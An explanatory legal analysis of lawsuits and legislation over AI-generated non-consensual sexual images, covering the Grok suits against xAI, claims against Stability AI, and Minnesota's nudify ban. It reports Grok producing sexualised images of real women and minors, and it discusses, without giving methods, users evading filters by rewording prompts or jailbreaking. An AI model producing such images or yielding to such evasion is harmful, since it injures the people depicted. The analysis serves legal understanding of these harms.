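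xAI would presumably emphasise what each alternative would cost its users. Public replies were part of the fun of @Grok, and most edited photographs were harmless. Anyone could abuse a deletion button to remove satire of a politician. Consent is the hardest, since no photograph shows it. But the company doesn't need to verify consent for every edit. It could simply refuse to remove clothing from pictures of real people, which is roughly what it announced on 14 January.

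Doe's alternative claim of a manufacturing defect looks much weaker. A manufacturing defect is a departure from a product's intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. Every user of @Grok had access to the same system, and Doe does not identify a design from which it departed.

### Did the missing safeguard cause the harm?

A careless company is liable only for harm that its carelessness caused. Doe alleges of several safeguards that the deepfakes "would never have been created" if xAI had used them properly. But no guardrail stops every attempt, so a court would have to ask whether a reasonable safeguard would probably have stopped the particular picture, which depends on what the user did.

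Three hypothetical users each obtain a picture of the same woman in transparent underwear. The first, who types a plain request and gets the picture at once, gives the victim her strongest case against the company. Almost any filter would have stopped him, so the missing filter caused the harm, and his misuse is so predictable that it doesn't break the chain of causation.

The second user gets eleven refusals, then succeeds with the twelfth wording. xAI can fairly say that its filter worked eleven times. The victim would do better to argue, as Harwood's alleged victims could, that a careful company would have suspended the account because of the refusals.

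The third user spends a weekend with a jailbreak that specialists have only just discovered. A well-designed filter would probably have failed too, in which case xAI's poor one made no difference. Deliberate evasion helps the company in this way because the effort a user needed is evidence of what reasonable safeguards would have achieved. Showing only that the user broke the terms of service proves much less, because the first user broke them as well.

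xAI may add that a determined user would have gone to a nudifier app instead. This might be true of some users, but another app would not have posted the result under the woman's own photograph, in front of her followers, from a widely read account.

The victim needs discovery to find out which kind of user she is dealing with, because the prompts and refusals are in xAI's records. These differences between users also make a class action harder. A court will normally certify a class action for damages only if the questions that class members share outweigh the individual ones. Whether Grok's design was defective is a shared question, but whether a particular woman consented and how hard the user had to work to get the picture may be individual ones. The judge could have the shared questions decided for the whole class and leave the rest for individual hearings, or limit the class to victims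 whose pictures users got with plain requests.

A user's evasion of the guardrails can also reduce what the company pays if it loses. Under California law, a negligent defendant may have to pay for all of a victim's economic losses, but it pays for harms such as distress only in proportion to its fault. If a jury put the distress at $100,000 and assigned 70% of the fault to the user and 30% to xAI, xAI would owe $30,000 and the victim would have to get the other $70,000 from the user.

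### Is this the kind of harm the law compensates?

Harm may be the most difficult element for Doe to establish. She describes shock, panic, disgust and a continuing fear that the picture will surface again. She also lost about five hours of unpaid work. These injuries are real, but negligence and product liability developed mainly to deal with physical injury and property damage. California allows damages for serious emotional distress without a physical injury in some negligence cases, typically where the defendant owed the plaintiff a direct duty, and xAI will argue that it owed Doe no such duty. Recovering for distress alone is even harder under strict product liability.

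Doe's privacy claims fit the injury better. California's right-of-publicity statute entitles a person to at least $750, plus any resulting profits, if someone knowingly uses her likeness in certain commercial ways without consent. Doe argues that xAI used women's likenesses to sell Grok. She says the free period that ended on 8 January worked like a trial, after which @Grok answered requests with a link to buy a subscription, starting at $8 a month. The argument is clever, but xAI will reply that the user chose the woman and that nobody at the company knew whose photograph it was.

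A realistic fake can support a defamation claim because a viewer may believe the woman posed for it. Doe says her picture had no mark showing it was artificial. But @Grok usually answered requests that were visible in the same thread, and anyone who saw "put her in a bikini" just above the picture would know Grok had made it. The claim becomes stronger once somebody saves the picture and shares it elsewhere without the request.

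A plaintiff has reason to bring so many claims together, since a judge who rejects one legal theory may accept another. The design claim requires Grok to be a product, while the defamation claim treats the picture it generated as a statement.

### The states' route: what did the companies promise?

Virginia and Oregon avoided several of these problems by suing under ordinary consumer-protection law. On 23 November 2026 their attorneys general, Jay Jones of Virginia and Dan Rayfield of Oregon, filed separate suits in their own state courts, Jones in Richmond and Rayfield in Multnomah County. Both sued SpaceX, X Corp. and the two companies that used to be called xAI. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) compares the complaints.

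Both center on the difference between what the companies told people and what Grok did. Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented which safeguards they had and how well they enforced them, and intentionally concealed risks. The states argue that people relied on these assurances when they used Grok or posted photographs on X. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the companies of promoting both products as safe while they "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards".

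In March, Baltimore objected under its own consumer-protection law to xAI's promotion of Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people (Insurance Journal, 2026).

A claim about the company's own statements is largely outside Section 230, since nobody else provided them. The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning in 2024 to an anonymous messaging app called YOLO, which had promised to unmask bullies and allegedly never did. The court let the family of a boy who had killed himself sue over that promise, but held that Section 230 blocked their claims that the app was badly designed. Attorneys general also don't normally have to prove that a particular person suffered a loss, so they avoid the difficulties over causation and distress.

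The states must identify a false promise. The companies can argue that a rule against explicit deepfakes governs users' conduct and does not guarantee that Grok will stop everyone who breaks it. Meta made a similar argument successfully in *Bouck*, where the plaintiffs treated its ban on scam advertisements as a promise to keep them off the site. The judge held that the terms imposed duties on users and contained only aspirations for Meta.

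Statements about what Grok can do help the states more than statements about what users are allowed to do. On 14 January Musk posted that, with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". A court could test that against Grok's actual output, although "supposed to" could be read as describing only what was intended. Virginia says that its investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the state sued. The details of those checks will matter, because even a few failures on plain requests would undermine a claim that Grok reliably refuses, but a real, imperfect filter would also produce a mixture of refusals and failures.

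The more openly xAI advertised Grok's "spicy" mode for sexual content, the easier it is to show that the company foresaw misuse, but the harder it is to show that customers expected Grok to refuse sexual requests. The states can answer that a customer who expects nudes of fictional people doesn't necessarily expect nudes of his classmates.

### Can a company escape by promising less?

A company can comply with a law against misleading statements by building better safeguards or by saying less about the ones it has. If Virginia's claims were the only ones available, xAI's cheapest response might be to delete the reassuring sentences from its website.

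Virginia partly covers this by alleging concealment. Oregon goes further, alleging that the companies failed to disclose known, significant defects when people received the product. It also alleges that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an "unconscionable" trade practice, a claim that would apply even to a company that had made no promises.

It is also the least certain. The examples of unconscionable tactics in Oregon's statute mostly involve a seller who exploits a customer, such as by taking advantage of the customer's ignorance, but the people in Grok's pictures were often not customers. The claim also challenges the design of the service, which gives the companies more room to raise Section 230 than they would have against a false advertising claim. Minnesota has dealt with the same problem with a statute specifically about nudification tools.

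### Penalties and the company's reply

The penalties depend on how the courts count violations.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Main allegations | Misrepresented safeguards and their enforcement; concealed risks | Misrepresented safety; failed to disclose defects; unconscionable practices |
| Maximum penalty for each wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Other remedies sought | Court order, restitution for consumers, return of gains | Permanent court order, return of gains |

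Oregon wants the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately, and plans to specify the penalties at trial. If a judge found twenty misleading statements and counted each once, the maximum would be $500,000, which is trivial for SpaceX. Counting each statement once for every customer who received it would raise the maximum to $5 billion if there were 10,000 such customers. *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes made* (Blair and Lewis, 2026) reports that Virginia accuses the companies of misleading millions of its residents, so the counting method could matter even at the lower rate.

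Fines go to the state, and Virginia is seeking restitution for consumers. A woman with an X account might qualify, but a child whose stepfather uploaded her photograph probably would not, and she would still have to bring her own case. Any order to change Grok would protect everyone in future, including her.

In its reply, which Silverman quotes, SpaceXSI blamed users for evading its safeguards and said it "acted promptly" to tighten protections "designed to refuse any request" for explicit images of minors or real people. This fairly answers the most serious accusation, that the company wanted these pictures, but it answers the states' claims less completely. If the company told the public that its safeguards worked, and plain requests got past them, it doesn't matter that other users were more devious.

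The reply also covers only "explicit" images, so the company could keep that promise and still let a stranger generate an image of Doe in a bikini.

The court orders may matter more than the fines, and both states will have to decide how to word them. No guardrail tested so far could satisfy an order to prevent every non-consensual picture. A judge could enforce an order to refuse plainly worded requests and to delete @Grok's pictures when the person in them objects, because a state investigator could check both with an ordinary account.

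## Who answers when the model and the app come from different companies?

The South Carolina woman and the two states are suing companies that built Grok and also offered it to the public. But many image apps run on another company's model and seldom disclose whose, which can make it hard for victims to know which developer to sue. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI over images that they believed an outside app had made with xAI's model. In July they amended the complaint to allege that the app relied on tools from Stability AI, the British company behind the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion.

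### What the teenagers allege

*Doe 1 v. X.AI* is a proposed class action in federal court in San José. In December 2025 an anonymous Instagram user warned the first plaintiff that someone she knew was sharing sexual images of her on Discord, a chat service. She found a collection there that included at least 18 other girls, many from her school. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that the offender made the images from ordinary photographs, including one from her yearbook, and traded them for sexual images of other children. Police arrested him later that month. They told another plaintiff's mother that he had used a phone app that drew on xAI's technology.

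Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs' law firm, based its theory of liability on that information. xAI runs its image model on its own servers and sells other companies access, so xAI's computers generate the pictures that users request through outside apps. The plaintiffs therefore alleged that xAI itself had produced, possessed and distributed the images. They called the app a "cut-out", a middleman that let xAI profit while shielding itself from liability. They pleaded most of this "on information and belief", the phrase American lawyers use for claims they believe but cannot yet prove.

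The theory had gaps from the start. The plaintiffs did not name the app. They pointed to a service for outside apps that xAI announced on 28 January 2026, with customers such as HeyGen and Invideo, but did not accuse any of those customers of making the images. The announcement came a month after the arrest, so the offender would have needed an earlier route to xAI's model. The plaintiffs also quoted xAI's instruction to Grok that "'teenage' or 'girl' does not necessarily imply underage". A jury may dislike that instruction, but xAI wrote it for its own chatbot, and an outside app normally supplies its own.

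Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) quotes the new allegation that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". Two more plaintiffs joined the suit at the same time. One is the Wyoming woman whose stepfather allegedly made about 7,000 images of her. The other, from Wisconsin, alleges that a classmate's adult relative altered a photograph from her eighth-grade graduation. Both say the offender used Grok itself, so their claims against xAI do not depend on any outside app.

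Accounts differ on whether the three teenagers still blame xAI as well. MLex's *Teens file amended US claims alleging Grok made sexual images of them* (2026) says the amended complaint alleges that one offender used Grok to alter pictures of high-school girls. That may be compatible with the new allegation, since he could have used two apps, or one app that offers several models. American plaintiffs may also plead alternative versions of the facts, to be resolved later on the evidence.

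| | xAI | Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whose images | The Wyoming and Wisconsin plaintiffs'; possibly the three teenagers' | The three teenagers' |
| How the offender allegedly reached the model | Through Grok | Through an app built on Stability AI's tools |
| Main accusations | Sold a tool for explicit images without adequate safeguards; sent the authorities reports that police could not use | Trained early models on data known to contain CSAM; later weakened its safeguards |
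| Alleged motive | Profit from sexual content | Winning back users |

The plaintiffs accuse the companies of producing CSAM, benefiting from sex trafficking, creating a public nuisance, negligence and defective design. In its July announcement, Lieff Cabraser (2026) added that by early 2026 the American clearing house for child exploitation had found 90% of xAI's reports not actionable because they left out information that would help police find the offender. If that figure is right, it weakens xAI's argument based on the number of reports it sends.

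Stability AI told Michigan Public that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong", and that it had "implemented robust safeguards". xAI did not respond to Michigan Public, or to CyberScoop for its article *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* (2026). No ruling on whether either company is liable had been reported by early December 2026. The ruling that Law360 reported in September kept a separate Grok case in San José, the class action that the South Carolina woman began.

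Neither version of the complaint names the app's operator as a defendant. The plaintiffs' lawyers note that such companies are often abroad, where an American judgment can be hard to enforce. But the operator's records would probably show which model made the pictures, and without those records the teenagers may struggle to prove their case against either developer.

In 1980 California's Supreme Court relaxed the requirement that plaintiffs identify which manufacturer harmed them. It let women sue several makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, even though they could not tell whose pills had injured them. Each maker would pay according to its share of the market, which was a fair guide to the harm it had caused because all the pills were made to the same formula. Image models, however, differ in their training data and guardrails, so dividing damages by market share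 would make a careful developer pay for images produced by a careless developer's model.

### The rule on component parts

New York's highest court ruled on a similar problem in 1916, after a wheel collapsed on Donald MacPherson's Buick and he was thrown out. Another company had made the wheel, and MacPherson had no contract with Buick because he had bought the car from a dealer. The court held Buick liable anyway. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that a company selling a finished car had to test the parts it bought. By the same reasoning, an app company cannot excuse itself by saying that another company made the model.

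Cardozo left open whether the maker of the wheel could be liable too. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, set out the modern answer in 1998 in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Someone who sells a component is liable for harm that the finished product causes in either of two situations:

- The component was defective in itself, and that defect caused the harm.
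- The seller substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Otherwise the supplier of a sound part is not liable, even if the supplier knows what the buyer is making. A company that sells a good electric motor isn't liable for a badly designed meat slicer. If it were, it would need experts on every machine its customers built and would have to second-guess customers who know their own products better. Giving technical advice about the motor does not by itself count as substantial participation. Tennessee's Supreme Court adopted the rule in 2001, which matters here because the complaint includes Tennessee subclasses.

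In 1998, a California appeals court applied a version of the rule to raw materials and rejected claims against General Electric over silicone that another company had used in breast implants. The court protected suppliers on four conditions. The material must not be inherently dangerous, the supplier must sell it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, the buyer must change it substantially during manufacture, and the supplier must have only a limited role in designing the end product.

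No court is known to have applied these rules to a sexual image from an AI model. The rules also apply only to products, and the companies dispute that their models are products. Negligence law covers services as well, so a victim could still sue the developer for negligence if a court decided that the model was not a product.

### When the developer hosts the model

A hosted model is an unusual component because the supplier never hands it over. General Electric had no control over its silicone once another company had put it in an implant, but in the March version of the facts, xAI received every request, made every picture, and could have refused at any time. The app might have passed the picture to the user unchanged, so xAI would have difficulty meeting California's condition that the buyer substantially changes the material.

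xAI could argue instead that it was supplying a service, because it performed work on request and delivered no goods. Strict product liability does not normally apply to services. But the negligence claim would remain, and the argument emphasises xAI's own part in making each picture, which makes it harder for the company to present itself as the maker of a neutral tool.

An experiment could help a court decide whether the model itself was defective. An expert would send forbidden requests directly to the model, using fictional adults where necessary to keep the test lawful. If the model complied with plain requests, the weakness existed before the app company did anything. If the model refused them, and produced pictures only because the app reworded customers' requests to get past the filters, the app company created the danger.

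Some cases would fall between these two. A film studio might have a good reason to buy access to a model with lighter filters. If the studio then resold that access to the public, a victim would have a better claim against the studio than against the developer. A developer that sold the same access to an app advertising that it could undress classmates would be much more exposed to liability, even if the model worked as intended.

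The law on negligent entrustment fits that last example better than the component rule does. Someone who supplies a thing to a person they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it can be liable for the result. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk driver. The teenagers' "cut-out" allegation resembles this, but they would have to prove what xAI knew about the app, and perhaps persuade a court that selling access to a server counts as supplying a thing under this rule.

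A developer can also become liable by helping to build the app. In the Florida case about the chatbot app Character.AI, the judge refused to dismiss the claims against either Google or the app company, as Harrison Dupré reported for Futurism. The judge accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker because the plaintiff alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegation was true.

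Ordinary customer support should not have the same effect. If answering an app company's technical questions made a developer responsible for the whole app, developers would have a reason to stop answering them, including those about safety. Designing an app's image feature with its owner, or tuning the model to produce the sexual content the app advertises, would be much closer to what the judge described.

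### What the contracts do

Developers try to settle most of this by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms have required app companies to follow its usage policies and to indemnify it against third-party claims over their apps. In return, OpenAI has promised to defend its business customers against claims that its service infringes intellectual property. So the developer takes on much of the copyright risk, and the app company takes on most of the rest.

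A developer's promise to cover copyright claims doesn't help an app company sued by the victim of a fake nude. These contracts also tend to cap what the developer owes its customer, often at the fees paid over the previous year. If an app company paid $6,000 in fees that year and owes a victim $500,000, such a cap would let it recover at most $6,000 from the developer, even if the model was at fault. It would have to find at least $494,000 elsewhere.

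Open-weight models come with licences instead. The original Stable Diffusion licence, from 2022, allowed anyone to use, alter and redistribute the model, but prohibited using it to exploit or harm minors. Anyone who passed on the model had to impose the same restrictions on the recipient. The licensor also reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", although it had no practical way to control copies that people had downloaded to their own computers.

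Meta's licence for its Llama language models goes further and requires the people who use or distribute them to indemnify Meta against third-party claims. That promise has some value from a large company with a reputation to protect, but very little from an anonymous person who retrains a model to make child abuse images and is unlikely to worry about breaking the licence.

These contracts, like the indemnity xAI demands from its users, determine only who finally bears a loss. They do not bind the girl in the photograph, because she did not agree to them. She also does not have to be a customer of either company to bring a strict product liability claim in California, which has allowed bystanders to bring such claims since 1969.

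A developer's terms can bind a victim who is also a user. In June a federal judge in New York enforced the clause in xAI's terms requiring Ashley St. Clair to sue in Texas, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026). Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that in July the judge refused to pause the transfer while she asked an appeals court to stop it.

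A licence that forbids the exploitation of minors can even help the victim, because it shows that the developer foresaw the danger. The developer can fairly reply that every responsible company forbids this, and that the law should not punish it for doing so. But the ban is a weak safeguard if nobody checks compliance, and a developer that relied on the licence alone would have to explain why it did nothing more.

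### When anyone can download the model

Stability AI's position is very different from xAI's. If the Tennessee app ran on downloaded weights, Stability AI never saw the offender's requests and could not have reported him to the police.

This complicates the teenagers' most valuable claim. Under Masha's Law, a federal statute, the victim of certain CSAM crimes can choose a fixed $150,000 instead of proving her losses. A class of 1,000 victims could claim $150 million. But the plaintiffs must show that the defendant committed one of those crimes, and the ones they cite require knowing production, distribution or possession. Against xAI, they can at least allege that the images were on its servers. Stability AI can answer that the app's computers made the images and that it did not know they existed.

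The teenagers have a stronger case on negligence and design defect, because these claims do not require the developer to have known about a particular picture. They concern what the developer controlled before release, including its training data, its tests and the terms on which it published the model.

Stability AI would probably respond that somebody altered its product. Manufacturers can often escape liability when a buyer substantially modifies a product after the sale, although some states make an exception for changes the manufacturer should have foreseen. Two New York cases about industrial machinery suggest which changes might excuse a manufacturer. In 1980 the state's highest court ruled for the maker of a plastic-moulding machine after a factory had cut a hole in its safety gate. Six years later the same court let a jury consider a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead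 guard, because the maker might have sold it for use without the guard, in which case removing the guard was not a modification.

The first release of Stable Diffusion had something like the forklift's guard, a separate classifier that checked finished pictures and that anyone running their own copy of the model could leave out. If the Tennessee app left it out, the plaintiffs could argue that Stability AI had published a model meant to work with or without the classifier. If someone had retrained the model on thousands of explicit photographs, that would be more like cutting a hole in the gate. New York law doesn't govern the teenagers' case, but a court in California or Tennessee would face much the same choice.

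An expert could again test this, here by comparing the app's model with the original weights. If the original could already make explicit pictures of adults, the dangerous ability was there when Stability AI released it. If the ability appeared only after retraining, whoever retrained the model was the developer who supplied it. The plaintiffs would need the app operator's copy of the model for this comparison, which is another disadvantage of the operator's absence from the case.

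In a copyright dispute over Stable Diffusion, Judge William Orrick in 2024 allowed a claim that Stability AI had induced others to infringe copyright. He wrote that the type of claim against the company depended partly on how the model "is implemented by users other than Stability itself", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). Publishing the weights did not by itself end Stability AI's responsibility for what other people did with them. But copyright has its own rules on inducement, so we can't tell from this decision whether the teenagers will win.

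### What changed between the versions of Stable Diffusion

The plaintiffs accuse Stability AI of learning how to make a safer model and then abandoning the improvement. The release history partly supports this.

Version 1, released in August 2022, was trained on images from LAION-5B, a list of links to about 5.85 billion images on the web. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported 3,226 suspected CSAM entries in the list, and outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them. That is about one in every 1.8 million entries, though the researchers thought they had missed some. The model could probably make abuse images without these entries, by combining what it had learned about children and about naked adults.

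CyberScoop reports the allegation that Stability AI released version 1.0 knowing it had trained the model on CSAM. The Stanford study alone cannot prove this because it appeared sixteen months after the release, so the plaintiffs need evidence of what the company knew in 2022. They might more easily prove that the company should have checked, since anyone who collects billions of pictures from the open web with little supervision can expect some to be illegal.

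The plaintiffs must also connect the Tennessee app to a model that Stability AI is responsible for. Runway, another company, published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion in October 2022, and Stability AI has said that it did not release that version. Version 1.5 became one of the most popular starting points for explicit image models. If the app used it, Stability AI could deny being the right defendant, and the plaintiffs would have to rely on Stability AI's part in creating the earlier versions.

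Version 2.0 followed in November 2022. This time Stability AI removed sexual material before training, using a classifier that estimated how likely each picture was to be unsafe. It discarded any picture that scored above 10%. Some users complained of censorship. Version 2.1 arrived within two weeks. For the last part of its training, the company raised the limit to 98%, so it discarded only pictures the classifier rated as almost certainly unsafe.

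Annika Martin, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told Michigan Public that the company "knew exactly how to rein this behavior in" and chose profit instead. Stability AI said at the time that the strict filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, which made the model worse at drawing them. This is plausible, because a filter that discards everything with an 11% chance of being unsafe will discard many beach photographs. But a limit of 98% is far looser, and the company would have to explain why it did not choose a limit in between.

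Michigan Public also describes research by academics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, MIT and elsewhere, who found that people often used a more recent Stability AI model to make explicit content. A larger share of that model's output was explicit than of version 2's. Version 2 was also much less popular than the models before and after it.

These findings are consistent with the plaintiffs' story but do not prove all of it. People who wanted explicit pictures would have avoided version 2, so the difference in output partly reflects who was using each model. Version 2 was also worse at imitating particular artists, which annoyed users who had no interest in pornography. The company also did not steadily loosen its filters afterward. When it released a version of Stable Diffusion 3 in June 2024, users mocked its mangled human bodies, and many blamed overly strict filtering.

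The plaintiffs may not need to prove the company's motive for the design-defect claim. Victims often have to show that a safer design was feasible, and here they can point to version 2.0, which Stability AI had built and released. The company can reply that a model nobody wants to use is not a reasonable alternative. It can add that a determined person could have restored the missing ability by retraining version 2.0, although that takes more effort and skill than leaving out a classifier.

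### Should publishing weights make a company liable?

People who publish open models object that such lawsuits would make them pay for strangers' crimes they cannot prevent. If responsibility should depend on control, the app company is the better defendant, and Stability AI does not become more responsible because that company is hard to find.

The potential liability also has no obvious limit. A company that hosts a model can charge each customer for the risk and stop serving those who seem dangerous. A university lab that gives a model away earns nothing from each download and cannot end the risk by withdrawing it. If publishers had to pay for every later misuse, probably only large companies would release powerful models, and they might prefer to keep them on their own servers. Hospitals and newspapers that want to run a model privately would then lose that option, and safety researchers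 would lose access to the weights they need to examine.

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, accepted some of these arguments. It considered the risks of releasing model weights openly, including fake sexual images, and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. It recommended monitoring the risks instead. But this advice was about whether to ban or license publication in advance. A government can reasonably leave publication unrestricted and still let injured people sue over careless releases.

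Liability might also do little for future victims. A judgment against Stability AI would not delete Stable Diffusion from anyone's computer, and an offender could switch to a model from a developer beyond the reach of American courts. But a judgment could still affect the next release. Most people who build nudifier apps adapt a model that somebody else paid to train, so their costs would rise if the most convenient models were harder to adapt.

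A developer could also argue that the Constitution protects publishing a model's weights as speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel treated the source code of an encryption program as protected speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion. The comparison is imperfect because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but nobody can read billions of numerical parameters.

Most of these objections concern events after release, when the developer has lost control. They are much weaker against a claim about training data or testing, because the developer has complete control at that stage and knows it won't be able to recall the model later. A court could hold developers liable only for failing to take the precautions a careful developer would take before release, such as searching the training data for known CSAM and checking what the model produces with its detachable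 filter switched off. A university that took those precautions would not have to pay if a stranger later retrained its model. Stability AI would have to justify raising its limit from 10% to 98%, perhaps by showing how many ordinary pictures of people the stricter filter had removed.

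## Can a law ban offering a tool that makes illegal images?

A company that took reasonable care can usually defeat a negligence claim, even if a user made an illegal image with its model. Minnesota adopted a stricter rule in 2026, when it banned offering a service that can "nudify" a photograph. The law has no defence for a company whose safeguards were good. xAI is challenging it in federal court, and an appeals court put the law on hold in October.

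Suppose an image generator receives a million requests for illegal images in a year and blocks 99.9% of them, letting 1,000 through. In a negligence case, each victim would have to show that a careful company would have blocked the image of her, and many would lose because few filters do better than this one. Under a ban on the capability, the company would have broken the law 1,000 times. To be sure of complying, it would have to remove the capability or refuse so broadly that it also blocked many lawful edits.

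A legislature might still prefer the ban, because victims would not have to prove what a better filter would have done. For an app whose only purpose is to undress people in photos, it makes little sense to ask whether the operator was careful.

### What Minnesota's law prohibits

Minnesota's legislators passed the law by 197 votes to 1 across both houses, and the governor signed it on 7 May 2026. It took effect on 1 August and covers only claims that arise on or after that date, so nobody can use it against xAI over the images Grok made the previous winter.

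Minnesota's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* applies to anyone who "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service". They must not let users access, download or use the service to nudify an image or video, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. The law also bans anyone from advertising or promoting such a service. It puts no duty on a user who only asks for an image.

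The law clearly covers deployers. It probably also covers a developer that hosts its own model, because the developer's computers make the picture. The words "software" and "download" suggest that the law could also reach the publisher of an open-weight model. But the publisher no longer controls downloaded copies, and a court would have to decide whether it still "owns" them as the law uses the word.

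To "nudify" is to alter or generate an image so that it shows an "intimate part" that the original image of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that individual. The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's statute on sexual offences, where the term covers the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast.

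The definition does not say that the body part must be bare, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office reads it broadly in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The office distinguishes a swimmer who chose to be photographed in a Speedo from a fully clothed person whom an AI tool depicts in one, and says that the law covers only the second picture. On that reading, the law also covers putting a clothed stranger in a bikini, the most common complaint about Grok.

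The only exemption is for services that require the user's "technical skill", defined as a substantial application of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment in shaping the output. Painting a nude body under a colleague's face in Photoshop takes that kind of skill, but typing five words into a chatbot does not. A company could try to argue that users need technical skill to get past its safeguards, which would make good safeguards a sort of defence. That argument seems weak, because the definition is about skill in making the picture and many people who jailbreak a model are copying somebody else's method.

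The law has no exception for consent, satire, news or medicine. It also does not require that the company knew about the picture or meant to allow it, so xAI calls it a strict-liability rule. A company might argue that it does not "allow" something it tries to block. That could help with the first prohibition, but the second, on nudifying an image for a user, does not contain the word "allow".

The person depicted can sue for up to three times her actual damages, including mental anguish, as well as punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. If a jury valued her distress at $20,000, she could receive as much as $60,000 before any punitive damages. Allowing damages for distress removes one of the main obstacles in the South Carolina woman's case against xAI, since plaintiffs often recover nothing for distress alone under ordinary negligence law. Section 230 might still be an obstacle,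 because the law expressly preserves its protections.

The state attorney general can also sue, and the money from those penalties goes towards grants for organisations that help crime victims.

### Would 100,000 images cost $50 billion?

xAI has warned that 100,000 offending images could bring a bill of $50 billion. The multiplication is correct:

100,000 × $500,000 = $50,000,000,000

But $500,000 is the maximum penalty for each time someone unlawfully accesses, downloads or uses the service, and the law sets no minimum. If a court set the penalty at $1,000 per violation, xAI would pay $100 million for the same 100,000. The law also counts uses of the service, not images, so the total might be lower if a session that produced ten pictures counted as one use. The US Constitution's ban on excessive fines also limits the total.

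An earlier draft set a penalty of "not less than $500,000" for each violation, according to a summary by the Minnesota House Research Department. That would have justified xAI's figure, because xAI would have owed at least $50 billion for 100,000 violations. Some news reports still describe the penalty as if it were fixed.

Even so, the maximum penalty is high enough to worry a careful company, which can't know in advance how lenient a judge will be. The company whose generator blocked 99.9% of a million forbidden requests could face penalties of up to $500 million for the remaining 1,000. Minnesota's lawyers note that SpaceX has set aside slightly more than that for possible losses in all its litigation over Grok and other matters.

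### xAI's free-speech objections

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. The company accepts that the state may act against fake nudes made without consent. Its main complaint is that the law also bans pictures that people have a right to make. Its lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the court that the state would punish xAI "for allowing a user to nudify themselves", as quoted in The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (2026). The company also gives the example of a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman.

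American courts apply "strict scrutiny" to most laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive effective way to serve it. xAI says Minnesota had less restrictive options, such as limiting the law to images that are made without consent and then distributed, or adding a safe harbour for companies that act in good faith.

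In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers strictly liable for stocking obscene books, even if they did not know what was in them. The justices reasoned that a bookseller facing such a rule would sell only the books he had inspected, and that the public would lose access to many lawful ones. An AI company liable for every mistake its filter makes has a similar reason to refuse lawful requests. xAI has one advantage over the bookseller because it can check every picture automatically, though not without mistakes.

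Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, expects the appeal to clarify what state of mind the First Amendment requires before a state can hold an AI company liable. Any state that wanted to copy Minnesota's law would then have to include the same requirement.

### The Justice Department's brief

On 18 August the US Justice Department filed a "statement of interest", which lets the federal government give its views without joining a case. The statement criticised the law but, Gizmodo reported, did not explicitly ask the judge to block it.

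The department compared the Minnesota law with federal statutes on the same subject. Those statutes punish only people who act knowingly, exempt matters of public concern and, for pictures of adults, apply only where the person did not consent. Minnesota's law has none of these limits. The department gave the example of an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which is legal under federal law but might break Minnesota's because "intimate part" includes a breast. It also repeated that the administration wants one national standard for AI instead of fifty state ones.

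A Minnesota attorney general is unlikely to spend much time on images of shirtless men, but a company can't rely on that, and the people depicted can sue too.

### How Minnesota answers

Minnesota first responds that xAI has no free-speech interest of its own. The state describes Grok Imagine as a tool and points out that xAI refers to "images and videos that users create" with it. On this view, if the pictures are the users' speech, only the users can object to the law on free-speech grounds. xAI is also a poor representative for users who want to nudify people, because it forbids the practice and has sued some of them.

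To defend itself against victims, xAI wants courts to treat each picture as the user's content. The more firmly it argues this, the harder it is to claim that Minnesota is restricting xAI's own speech. Minnesota's argument that Grok is only a tool could weaken a victim's case against xAI, because she needs the court to accept that Grok created the picture.

The state then argues that the law regulates conduct, the offering of a particular technical feature, and should face only "intermediate scrutiny". That test requires the law to serve a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Minnesota borrows a comparison from a federal appeals court, which likened trafficking in software that breaks digital locks to selling lock picks for burgling bookshops, where the sale is still conduct even though the burglar wants books.

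The comparison works well for a nudifier app but less well for an image generator that also makes coloring pages and advertisements. It is also hard to accept that the law has nothing to do with content, because whether a company breaks it depends on what a picture shows.

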